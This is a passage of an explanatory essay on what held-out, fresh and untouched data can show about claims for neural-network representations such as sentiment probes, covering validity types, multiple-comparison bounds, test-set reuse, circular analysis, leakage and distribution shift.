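# Fresh and untouched data as evidence for claims about learned representations

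## Claims about representations, and what makes data fresh or untouched

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, before it produces an output. The pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. Much of interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, consists of claims about these patterns, such as that a certain neuron responds to dogs or that two networks arrange the same set of pictures in much the same way. Researchers usually get their evidence for such claims by running inputs through the network and recording the activations, and seldom from the weights alone. A claim about representations therefore usually depends on a particular corpus, a body of inputs that someone collected from a certain source, at a certain time, with a certain rule for what to leave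 out. The claim may not hold for inputs collected differently.

A researcher who worries about this can set aside part of the corpus for a final test or collect new inputs. The set-aside part shares the peculiarities of the corpus it came from, so it doesn't provide the same evidence as new inputs. The two are easy to confuse because researchers use terms such as "held-out" and "independent" for both.

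### A sentiment direction

Suppose a researcher has a thousand film reviews from one website, half with high star ratings and half with low, and a toy network whose middle layer has only three activations. The activations average (2, 1, 0) for the favourable reviews and (0, 1, 1) for the hostile ones. Subtracting the hostile average from the favourable one gives (2, 0, −1). These numbers are the weights of a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations. A new review with activations (1.5, 3, 0.5) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 along this direction. The favourable average scores 4 and the hostile average −1. With the cut-off halfway between them, at 1.5, the new review counts as favourable. The direction and cut-off together make a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Researchers often use logistic regression to choose a probe's weights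 instead of subtracting averages.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to make a similar claim without labels. It is a second network that learns to express each pattern of activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, often thousands. The researcher then looks at the inputs on which one feature is most active and names the feature after what they share, such as "positive sentiment" if they are all rave reviews. The choice of corpus affects both the training of the autoencoder and the naming of its features, which may use the same body of text or different ones.

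Real studies involve more dimensions but follow much the same pattern. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled a template for a short film review with positive or negative words and fitted a sentiment direction in five ways. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early open language model, the five directions nearly agreed, with cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.73 and 0.99. The team also tested whether the directions affect the output of Pythia-1.4b, another open model. They copied the value along each direction from a positive text to a negative one, or the reverse, and counted how often the model's classification flipped. The most effective direction flipped it for every templated review, but for only 53.5% of reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection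 of human-labelled, one-sentence reviews that are also about films. The rate for the direction fitted by logistic regression fell from 86.4% on the templated reviews to 16.8% on the Treebank.

### The parts of the claim

The invented study might end with the sentence "the model represents sentiment here". To make that claim complete, the researcher would need to specify five things. The model is one network at one layer. The concept is sentiment, which the researcher labelled using star ratings. The measure is a score along a direction with a cut-off; editing the activations and observing the output would measure something else. The inputs are a thousand film reviews from one website. The intended scope is the further inputs on which the researcher would expect the claim to hold, which could be other reviews from that site, reviews of anything, or all English prose.

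The short sentence still names the model and the concept but refers to the layer only as "here". A reader can find the measure and the inputs in the methods section, but the scope may not be stated anywhere, and a reader who assumes a broad one will take away a much larger claim than the data can support. In *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) distinguish the population of interest, to which researchers mean their findings to apply, from the sampling frame, the pool from which the sample came. The population of interest is typically broader, and they note that articles do not always state it.

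Restoring the missing parts makes a claim clumsier, but it lets another researcher check it. For their treebank test, Tigges and colleagues kept only phrases that Pythia-1.4b already classified correctly, which removed 17% of the examples, and then paired phrases of equal length. The 53.5% therefore supports a claim like this one: in Pythia-1.4b, exchanging the value along this direction at a single layer reverses the model's classification of about half of a set of film-review phrases it had originally got right.

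The measure needs as much scrutiny as the inputs. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports results from probes on a model with half a billion parameters. A probe using all the activations correctly classified 89.1% of the examples in SST-2, a two-way version of the treebank. Probes confined to seven random dimensions still averaged an AUROC of 0.695. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) Evidently, some information about sentiment is available almost anywhere in these activations. A successful probe shows that a classifier can recover this information, but not that the network uses it or that the probe has found a privileged direction.

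### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists have a settled vocabulary for the ways such an inference can go wrong. It dates from 1957, when the psychologist Donald Campbell separated two questions. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) described internal validity as the question of whether the treatment made a difference in this specific experiment, and external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables the effect generalises to. Cook and Campbell expanded the two types of validity to four in 1979, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) revised the definitions in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*.

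Statistical-conclusion validity concerns the inference that two things vary together, and how strongly. If the researcher with the film reviews tried forty layers and reported the best one, the accuracy may be partly due to luck. Internal validity concerns whether the relationship is causal in the study as run. When an edit along the sentiment direction changes the model's output, the value along that direction may be responsible, or the edit may have disrupted the activations more generally. Construct validity concerns the inference from the particulars of a study to the general concept in the claim, here from star ratings to sentiment. External validity concerns whether the relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures.

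Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, applies the scheme to classifiers, where a predictive relationship has to generalise rather than a causal one. Her example is sentiment analysis, where researchers commonly apply a model trained on Yelp reviews to student surveys, in which the same word may express a different sentiment. Her example for construct validity is a 2016 paper that claimed to infer criminality from photographs of faces. The non-criminal faces came from personal and professional websites, where people tend to smile, and the criminal ones came from formal identification photographs, where they mostly don't. Critics concluded that the classifier had learned to detect smiles.

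Shadish and colleagues argue that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs or methods. They open with Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to subtle cues from the people around him. His answers were often right, but the inference that he could do arithmetic was wrong, and having the same people ask him more sums would not have exposed the error.

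The phrase "internal validation" is confusing here because, in research on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome, it has little to do with Campbell's internal validity. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, use it for any evaluation on the same data, or the same data source, used to develop the model. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, say that it focuses on reproducibility and overfitting, which is narrower than ruling out rival explanations. A random split of the face photographs would have put smiling non-criminals and unsmiling criminals in both the training and test sets, so the classifier would have passed internal validation.

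### Fresh and untouched

Even clinical researchers differ on where internal validation ends and external validation begins. A review of the guidance, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, counts a test as internal if the subjects come from the same data source or the same underlying population. Collins and colleagues count a new sample from the same population as external. They also complain that researchers call the two halves of a random split "independent". They consider this a misnomer because both halves come from one dataset, even though no patient appears in both.

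Test data are untouched if they did not influence any decision in the analysis before the final test, and fresh if somebody gathered them separately from the original study. Distinguishing the two properties clears up much of the confusion, because data can have either one without the other, as the film-review example shows.

| | Untouched | Touched |
|---|---|---|
| Not fresh | A fifth of the film reviews, which nobody opened before the final test | A fifth of the film reviews, which the researcher scored after every change of layer |
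| Fresh | Hotel reviews that another team collected and scored once, after the researcher had fixed the direction and the cut-off | Hotel reviews that another team collected, and on which the researcher then chose the layer |

*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* quotes a cancer study that kept its validation data strictly untouched, though the data was not fresh. The primary investigator had access only to the training set, and a separate researcher who had taken no part in that analysis re-tested the findings on the validation set. The guide's ideal is completely independent data, preferably from different investigators, under conditions set in advance, which would be both fresh and untouched.

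Data that is fresh but touched is harder to spot, because a new corpus looks like a hard test. The treebank in the study by Tigges and colleagues was fresh, because other people had collected and labelled it years earlier. But the reported flip rates are the best found across layers, so the treebank scores helped to choose the layer. The problem is mild here, because picking the best layer raises the scores and so cannot explain why they were low.

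Whether data is untouched also depends on whose decisions one has in mind. The same team drew random text from OpenWebText, which they describe as GPT-2's pretraining dataset. They had fitted their directions on other text, but the network had learned from this kind of material. That hardly matters for a claim about how GPT-2 handles ordinary web text, though it would matter a good deal for a claim about text unlike anything in its training. Data also stops being untouched once someone looks at it, whereas a separately gathered corpus stays separate however often people consult it.

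Fresh data comes in two grades, depending on whether it shares the original data's collection process. Another thousand film reviews from the same website, gathered by the same rules a month later, share that process. Hotel reviews from a different site are new-source data. Collins and colleagues make the same distinction for external data. Testing a model on data from the same or a similar population assesses its reproducibility, and testing it on data from a different population assesses its transportability. There are also formal accounts of transfer between populations.

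### Replication

Campbell and Stanley warned that successful experiments need replication "at other times under other conditions" before anyone can interpret them with confidence. Replication is commonly understood as repeating a study's procedure and seeing whether the finding recurs, a definition that Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, call "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". Nobody can repeat every detail of a study, and the definition doesn't settle which changes are small enough to allow. If an American study in English is repeated in the Philippines with participants who speak Tagalog, for example, it doesn't settle whether the materials must stay in English.

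They propose instead that a replication is a study for which any outcome would count as diagnostic evidence about a claim from earlier research. A consistent result must raise confidence in the claim, and an inconsistent one must lower it. Testing on a reserved split, however well guarded, is not a replication in this sense because it is the last step of the original study.

Running the original code on the original reviews is reproduction. Refitting the direction on those reviews with logistic regression tests robustness, because it applies a different analysis to the same data. Collecting new reviews and following the original method as closely as possible is usually called direct replication. Studying the same question with another method, such as editing activations instead of fitting a probe, is conceptual replication. Nosek and Errington criticize the distinction between direct and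 conceptual replication. They argue that many conceptual replications meet only half of the definition of replication, because a success would strengthen the claim but a failure would at most show a limit on where it holds. They call such a study a generalizability test. To tell it from a replication, they suggest asking whether an inconsistent outcome would reduce one's confidence in the claim.

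The claim that a direction encodes sentiment does not specify which texts it covers, and the meaning of a failure depends on that scope. Suppose the direction fails on hotel reviews. If the researcher had claimed that it encodes sentiment in English reviews generally, the failure is evidence against her claim. If she had claimed this only for film reviews, the failure shows a limit on how far the claim extends. If she had stated no scope, she can choose the interpretation that suits her after seeing the result, which is why Nosek and Errington want researchers to commit beforehand. They admit that this will not settle everything, because people will disagree about what counts as a replication and any failure is ambiguous. Otto Loewi's experiment on chemical transmission in the frog's vagus nerve repeatedly failed when others, and Loewi himself, tried to repeat it, until it emerged that he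 had originally used winter frogs and the later attempts had used summer frogs.

Their definition is awkward for a young field, because a researcher whose theory predicts nothing definite about new inputs can treat every failure as a limit on where the theory applies. Nosek and Errington respond that staying close to the original procedure is a sensible stopgap while theory is immature, since it leaves less room to argue about what a failure means. Theory is arguably still immature in much of interpretability.

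### What is supposed to generalise

Even after a researcher has stated a claim's scope, it can still be unclear what is supposed to generalize. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three objects of external validity: an observed pattern, a learned model and a learning algorithm. An observed pattern is a finding about the world, such as that the median active sender of US campaign emails in the 2020 election cycle used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of their emails. One can ask whether the frequency is similar in other cycles. A learned model is the particular function that training produced, such as an influenza forecaster meant for medical centres, which might or might not do as well in other years. A learning algorithm is the procedure that produces such functions. For example, a team that devised a method for assigning refugees to resettlement sites claimed that governments could use the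 method, but did not claim that they could deploy the specific model the team had trained.

Representation claims divide in the same way, and results on a single new corpus can support some and count against others. The pattern is that favourable and hostile texts separate at a certain layer. The learned model is the direction (2, 0, −1) with its cut-off of 1.5, and the algorithm is subtracting one average from the other. If the old direction fails on hotel reviews, the learned model has failed to transfer. But if subtracting averages on labelled hotel reviews gives a new direction that works on further ones, the pattern still holds and the algorithm still works. A researcher who reports only the refitted direction's accuracy has tested the algorithm on hotel reviews, but has not shown whether the network uses one sentiment direction for both kinds of text.

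## What untouched data from the same source can establish

A researcher looking for a neuron that responds to sentiment usually tries many. GPT-2 small produces 768 activations per layer for each token, and a computer can score all of them against labelled reviews in seconds. She will then report the neuron that scored best. But the best of many scores tends to be too high, even when she computed each one correctly. She can correct this error by scoring the chosen neuron again on reviews she left untouched during the search, even if they come from the same website as the rest.

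### The best of 768 useless neurons

Suppose that none of the 768 neurons is related to sentiment. The researcher has 100 reviews, half of them favourable, and she classifies a review as favourable when a neuron's activation exceeds some cut-off. Each classification is then no better than a coin toss. A neuron gets 50 reviews right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and has a chance of about 0.0009 of getting 66 or more right. If the neurons' errors are independent, the chance that at least one neuron gets 66 or more right is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)⁷⁶⁸, or about one half. The best neuron will therefore score about 66% by luck, and a reader who saw only that neuron would think the result highly significant.

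She then fixes the neuron and its cut-off and scores it on another 100 balanced reviews that she hasn't opened. These reviews didn't influence which neuron she picked, so the luck doesn't carry over. The expected score is 50% again, and about 96% of the time it will fall between 40% and 60%.

Selection also inflates real effects. If every neuron truly classified 60% of reviews correctly, the neuron that did best on the first hundred reviews would score about 75% on them and about 60% on the second hundred. A drop on untouched data therefore doesn't prove that a finding was spurious, and the finding should be judged by its score on that data rather than by the size of the drop.

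In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of places tested, found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and correlated the main axes of variation at each layer with the sentences' sentiment labels. Without a correction for multiple tests, some of the correlations were statistically significant.

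They also trained a simple probe on the random network, and it did better than chance under cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the rest. This result is harder to dismiss, because even random weights turn different words into different activations. A probe can therefore learn which words tend to occur in favourable reviews, and it would also beat chance on untouched reviews. Untouched data can rule out a lucky search, but finding out whether training put the information there requires comparing the trained network with a randomised one.

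### Hoeffding's bound

An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the size of the remaining uncertainty. Let *a* be a frozen probe's true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right of all the reviews that the source could supply, and let *â* be its accuracy on *n* untouched ones. Then, for any margin *t*,

P(|*â* − *a*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). With 1,000 reviews the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a probe that scores 80% has a true accuracy between 75.7% and 84.3%, with 95% confidence. The bound holds for any probe and any network, so it is conservative. The usual normal approximation would give a margin of about 2.5 points here.

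For *k* candidates, the chance that at least one score is off by *t* or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2*k* exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this bound to 5% gives a margin of √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)). For 768 candidates and 1,000 reviews, the margin is 7.2 points. It applies to all 768 scores at once, so it covers the best one, whichever that is.

| Test items | One frozen probe | 768 candidates | A million candidates |
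|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 22.7 points | 29.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 7.2 points | 9.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |

The lucky neuron's 66% on 100 reviews is 16 points above 50%, well within the margin of 22.7 points, so a researcher who reported the size of her search would have claimed nothing. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, because it depends only on the logarithm of that number, whereas halving the margin takes four times as many items. If she had 1,000 reviews, searching on 500 and testing the winner on the other 500 would give a margin of 6.1 points, slightly better than the 7.2 points from searching on all of them.

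These figures rest on assumptions that are easy to break. The items must be independent draws from the source, and the score must be an average over single items, as accuracy is. AUROC needs a version of the bound made for pairs, because it depends on how items rank against one another, as Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*. The researcher must also have fixed her candidates before anyone looked at the test items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, call the independence of classifier and test set "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning". The count *k* must include the layers and cut-offs that she tried and dropped.

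### Reusing a test set

A researcher may score her probe on the test set, see 71%, then move to another layer and score again. She chose the second probe because of the first one's score, so it depends on the test reviews. This is adaptive reuse, and no list of candidates made beforehand would contain everything she might try. It needn't involve dishonesty. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, in *The worst of both worlds*, describe analysts who choose how to transform data or remove outliers after seeing how each choice affects the result, without realising that this is improper.

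Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 20,000 items with 10,000 random attributes each, gave every item a random label, and split the items equally into a training set and a holdout set. Their simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard deviation of chance variation in each. The analyst then built a classifier that predicted the label by a vote of 500 of the remaining attributes. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

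Checking each attribute on the holdout set offered so little protection because many useless attributes passed by luck and their small correlations added up. Of 10,000 useless attributes, about 500 pass both checks. Their correlations with the label in the holdout set average only about 0.015, but the analyst counts each one in the direction that favours the right label. Together they shift the vote towards that label by about 7.6, against random variation of about 22 (the square root of 500), which makes the vote correct about 63% of the time.

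Treating the 10,000 attributes as 10,000 candidates wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the bound would then give a margin of only 2.5 points. That count is wrong because the final classifier was not one of those candidates. One proper way to count, developed by Dwork and colleagues, is based on how much the analyst learned from the holdout set. If she asked it ten yes-or-no questions, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of answers, so she could have ended up with at most 1,024 probes. The bound for *k* candidates then gives a margin of 7.3 points on 1,000 items. The simulated analyst in effect asked 10,000 such questions, one per attribute. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

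Adaptive reuse therefore makes the worst case much worse. For candidates fixed in advance, the error grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. For *k* adaptively chosen classifiers, it can grow with the square root of *k* itself, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) summarise in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Ordinary research may stay far below this limit, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer a partial explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They proved that reuse does less harm when the models make similar predictions, since many similar models amount to fewer distinct attempts.

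Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout. A program called Thresholdout holds the holdout set, and the analyst can only submit questions to it. For each question, such as the accuracy of a certain probe, the program compares the answer on the training set with the answer on the holdout set. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and counts the question toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. The noise limits how much any single holdout item can influence what the analyst sees, an idea from differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the number of overfitted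 ones grows more slowly than the square of that size.

Thresholdout stopped the overfitting on the random data. When 20 attributes had a weak real connection with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the experiments used looser settings than the proof requires. For 768 questions with answers accurate to within 10 points and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.7 million holdout items. Few interpretability researchers have that many labelled examples, so for most of them it is more practical to set aside a test set and use it once.

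### Circular analysis

A researcher can also spoil a test set without looking at a test score. Suppose she picks the 50 neurons that correlate best with sentiment across all 1,000 reviews, then trains a probe on those neurons using 800 of the reviews and tests it on the other 200. She doesn't train the probe on those 200 reviews, but she used them to choose the neurons. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or double dipping.

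In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) analysed brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans, including those later used for testing, to select the voxels (small cubes of brain volume) that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the judgement the person was making and the category of object on view with over 90% accuracy, and it did the same when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they repeated the selection without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75%,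 which was still significant, so the circular analysis had made a non-existent effect look as strong as a real one.

Careful statistics during selection don't prevent bias when the same data are used for a later test. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it with a properly corrected test of A against D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, because the search tended to include voxels at the region's edge where noise happened to raise the response to A.

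The team found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the distorted result and the distortion may be small. Researchers may not know how much they have double-dipped. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, they often alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

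The solution is to select the neurons using data that play no part in the test. In cross-validation, this means choosing the 50 neurons again in each round, using only that round's training data. The chosen neurons will vary between rounds, so the average accuracy describes the procedure of picking 50 neurons and fitting a probe to them. To make a claim about 50 particular neurons, a researcher has to settle on those neurons first, then test them on reviews that she has used for nothing else.

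Finding clusters and then testing whether they differ is a related mistake, and a reserved split doesn't always cure it. If we draw 1,000 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and cut them into two "clusters" at zero, the clusters' averages will be about −0.8 and 0.8. A t-test will give a value of about 42, when anything above about 2 counts as significant. Cutting another 1,000 untouched numbers at the same point will produce about the same difference, because the cut itself creates it. A researcher who has clustered a network's activations therefore needs to test the clusters on something that had no part in forming them, such as the reviews' star ratings. If she wants to claim that the activations fall into separate groups, she should compare her clusters with those the same algorithm finds in a single featureless cloud of points.

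*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a study that sorts neurons by their activity before a manipulation and then finds that the initially quiet ones have become more active. Noise alone would produce this, since some neurons were quiet only by chance in the first measurement. New data from the same source does help here, because the researchers can sort the neurons using one baseline recording and measure the change relative to a second.

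### Near-duplicates and shared authors

Even a test set that nobody has looked at may not be fully independent of the training set. If the film website carries the same review twice with a comma changed, a random split will sometimes put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. This is a form of leakage, in which training gives a probe information about the test reviews that it wouldn't have about new ones. If a fifth of the test reviews are near-copies of training reviews, and the probe gets all of those right but only 70% of the others, it will score 76%.

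Researchers can search for copies. The team that built CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, looked for each picture's nearest neighbours and removed near-duplicates. When Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, they discarded any new picture with a near-duplicate in the original collection and inspected each picture's ten nearest neighbours by hand. Paraphrased texts are harder to catch, because two reviews can make the same points in different words.

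Shared authorship is more troublesome because items by the same author need not look alike. Suppose 50 critics each wrote 20 of the 1,000 reviews, and every critic either likes everything or hates everything. A probe that detects each critic's style can classify the reviews perfectly without representing sentiment. A random split puts reviews by every critic in both the training and test sets, so the test won't reveal the problem. The probe would do no better than chance on reviews by new critics. The same thing can happen with several recordings of one speaker, or with sentences made from one template.

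To prevent this, the researcher splits the data by group, putting all of a critic's reviews in either the training set or the test set. The principle, from Hornung and colleagues, is that test data should resemble the new observations to which the model will be applied. A random split is therefore right for a claim about further reviews by the same 50 critics, but she should split by critic if the claim covers reviews by anyone who writes for the site.

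Groups also make the margin of error too small if the researcher treats related observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, calls this pseudoreplication. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Suppose the researcher tests a frozen probe on 1,000 reviews by 50 critics, all new to it. Hoeffding's bound for 1,000 independent items gives a margin of 4.3 points, but if the probe tends to be right or wrong about all of a critic's reviews together, she has little more than 50 independent observations. Treating each critic's average as a single item gives a margin of 19 points, which holds however similar a critic's reviews are.

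Splitting by group can mean discarding much of the data when groups overlap. If every speaker in a set of recordings reads the same sentences, holding out a fifth of the speakers still leaves every sentence in both the training and test sets. Holding out a fifth of the sentences as well leaves 64% of the recordings for training and 4% for testing. The researcher has to discard the other 32%, because each of those recordings shares a speaker with one set and a sentence with the other. Splitting by group is impossible when all the data belong to one group, as with the film reviews that Tigges and colleagues made from a single template. A researcher also can't split by a grouping that she never recorded, such as which reviews a studio paid for.

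### One source only

Suppose she avoids all of these problems by removing the duplicates, splitting by critic, freezing the probe and opening the test set once. Hoeffding's bound then applies to the source that supplied the test items. Recht and colleagues state formally that two test sets should give the same accuracy, up to sampling error, if they come from the same distribution. They add that it is often hard to argue that a new set does, because researchers usually lack a precise definition of the distribution they sampled. Hullman and colleagues list faith in train-test splits among the habits that make machine-learning researchers overconfident, since people may later use a model on data from a different distribution.

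More data from the same source doesn't show how well a probe works on other sources. With a million independent film reviews in her test set, the researcher would know her probe's accuracy on that website to within 0.14 percentage points, but the bound would still allow any accuracy from 0 to 100% on hotel reviews.

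## Why a finding can hold in one corpus and fail in the next

Suppose the researcher's probe does well on untouched film reviews but no better than chance on hotel reviews from another site. The network, the direction and the cut-off haven't changed, so the difference must come from the reviews, their labels or the way she scores them. Some of these differences could produce this result even if the network does represent sentiment.

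### A cue that works in one corpus only

Suppose that 90% of the favourable reviews on the film website (corpus A) contain an exclamation mark and 90% of the hostile ones don't. If the activations encode the presence of exclamation marks, logistic regression can find a direction that tracks it. A probe that relies only on exclamation marks will classify 90% of the reviews used to fit it correctly. It will also score 90% on the reserved split, where exclamation marks follow the same pattern.

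On the hotel site (corpus B), half of the reviews of each kind contain an exclamation mark, so the probe scores 50%. On an electronics complaints site (corpus C), angry customers use most of the exclamation marks. The cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so the probe scores 10%, worse than guessing.

A probe can fail in the same way even if the activations contain a real sentiment signal. Suppose this signal agrees with the label 80% of the time in all three corpora, and its errors are independent of the cue's. Logistic regression fitted on corpus A weights each signal in proportion to the log of its odds of being right, which is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the cue and ln 4 ≈ 1.4 for sentiment. The cue has the larger weight, so the probe follows it whenever the two disagree and gives the same answers as a probe that reads only the cue. If the researcher instead fits the probe on equal numbers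 of reviews from A and C, the cue agrees with the label half the time overall and gets a weight of zero.

| Probe | A, reserved split | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the cue | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Reads both signals, fitted on A | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Reads both signals, fitted on A and C | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who saw the second probe fail on C might conclude that the network doesn't represent sentiment, although the information was available. Someone who compared the probes only on A would choose one of the two that fail elsewhere.

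In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023), Elangovan, He and colleagues looked for such a cue in a working model. They had trained BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, to recognise when an abstract describes phosphorylation, a chemical modification, between two proteins. On the official test set, 62.5% of the relationships it flagged were correct. Experts had earlier checked 30 of its high-confidence findings in other abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and judged only six correct.

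The team listed some surface features of the text, such as how much of it consists of the two proteins' names and how close those names are to a trigger word. They fitted a small decision tree to these features and the output of a simple word-counting model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the test set, the tree reached 0.55 when fitted to the true labels and 0.73 when fitted to BioBERT's answers. On the new abstracts, it reached 0.85 with BioBERT's answers. The surface features therefore predicted BioBERT's answers better than they predicted the true labels. They predicted the true labels about as well in the training set (0.54) as in the test set, which the team found unsurprising because both came from a random split of one dataset.

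This is good evidence that BioBERT relied on surface patterns, but not conclusive, because a model could agree with a decision tree for other reasons. On a second dataset, about proteins and chemicals, the same method found no clear pattern. As Elangovan and colleagues admit, the method can only detect cues that somebody has thought to list, and a large model may have learned thousands of rarer ones.

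Merging sources can create a cue too. The same paper describes a hypothetical sentiment dataset with 500 customer emails from each of two companies, one of which gives better service and has a signature line in its emails. A model could then predict satisfaction from the signature.

### Activations that never vary

A narrow corpus can also leave part of a probe undetermined. In the toy network, the sentiment direction had weights (2, 0, −1) and a cut-off of 1.5. Suppose the network has a fourth activation that equals 1 for every film review. Giving it a weight of 1 adds 1 to every review's score, and raising the cut-off to 2.5 cancels the change. The original and modified probes therefore classify every film review identically, so testing them on more film reviews would not show which is better.

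Suppose the fourth activation equals 5 for every hotel review and the other three behave as they did for film reviews. The first probe still works, but the second gives favourable hotel reviews an average score of 9 and hostile ones an average of 4. Both averages are above the cut-off of 2.5, so it classes nearly every review as favourable and its accuracy is about 50%. Its AUROC is unchanged because every hotel review's score has moved up by the same amount, which keeps them in the same order. The researcher could repair this probe by moving the cut-off, but a new cut-off wouldn't help the probe that reads exclamation marks.

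Real activations may also lie along a curve. A straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well and be badly wrong further along, so a direction fitted to inputs with similar activations may fail on inputs whose activations differ more. Texts made from a single template are an obvious case of inputs with similar activations, since they share their length, grammar and most of their words. Curvature might explain part of the drop that Tigges and colleagues found between templated reviews and the treebank, but we can't distinguish it from other explanations using their flip rates alone.

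### Labels, class frequencies and time

The label "favourable" can mean different things in two corpora. Suppose the film corpus labels four- and five-star reviews favourable and one- and two-star reviews hostile, and leaves out three-star reviews. The hotel corpus includes three-star reviews and labels them favourable. If they make up a fifth of that corpus and the probe classes all of them as hostile, it can't score above 80% there. Star ratings also record what the reviewer felt about the film, whereas paid annotators record how a sentence sounds to a reader, so a sarcastic review may get opposite labels. The researcher can check for such differences by relabelling a sample of the second corpus under the first corpus's rules.

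Class frequencies can change a probe's score even when its accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of favourable reviews and 70% of hostile ones. Its overall accuracy is 80% if the two are equally common, 88% if nine-tenths of the reviews are favourable, and 72% if only a tenth are. Its precision, the share of reviews it labels favourable that are favourable, falls from 75% in the balanced corpus to 25% in the corpus with a tenth favourable. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem, as does reporting AUROC.

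BioBERT may have done poorly on new abstracts partly because genuine phosphorylation relationships were rarer in them. The official test set contained 44 genuine relationships among 352 candidates, or 12.5%. BioBERT flagged 24 candidates, of which 15 were genuine (a precision of 62.5%), so it found 34% of the genuine relationships and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other candidates. If only 2% of the candidates in the new abstracts were genuine, the same two rates would give a precision of about 19%, close to the six in 30 that the experts found. Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because the experts checked only high-confidence findings, which should have been more precise than the rest. Still, comparing precision alone can't show how much of the drop was due to surface cues.

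Any of these differences can also arise within a single source over time. A review site may change its rating scale or attract angrier customers, and a word such as "sick" may turn from an insult into praise. Recent reviews also mention films that came out after the network's training ended. Sorting test items by date can reveal a gradual decline in how well a finding holds, but only up to the present. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) point out in *External Validity* that nobody can verify an inference about the future at the time of the study.

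### Diagnosing a failure

Two corpora usually differ in many ways at once, so when a finding fails in the second, the failure alone doesn't show which difference caused it. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) illustrates this with an invented experiment on jury service. A research group sends reminder postcards to people in Riverside County, California, who have received a jury summons. Half of the postcards, chosen at random, mention fines and imprisonment, and these raise turnout by 10%. The group publishes the claim that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. It then repeats the experiment in Orange County, which is richer, finds no effect and concludes that affluence suppresses the effect.

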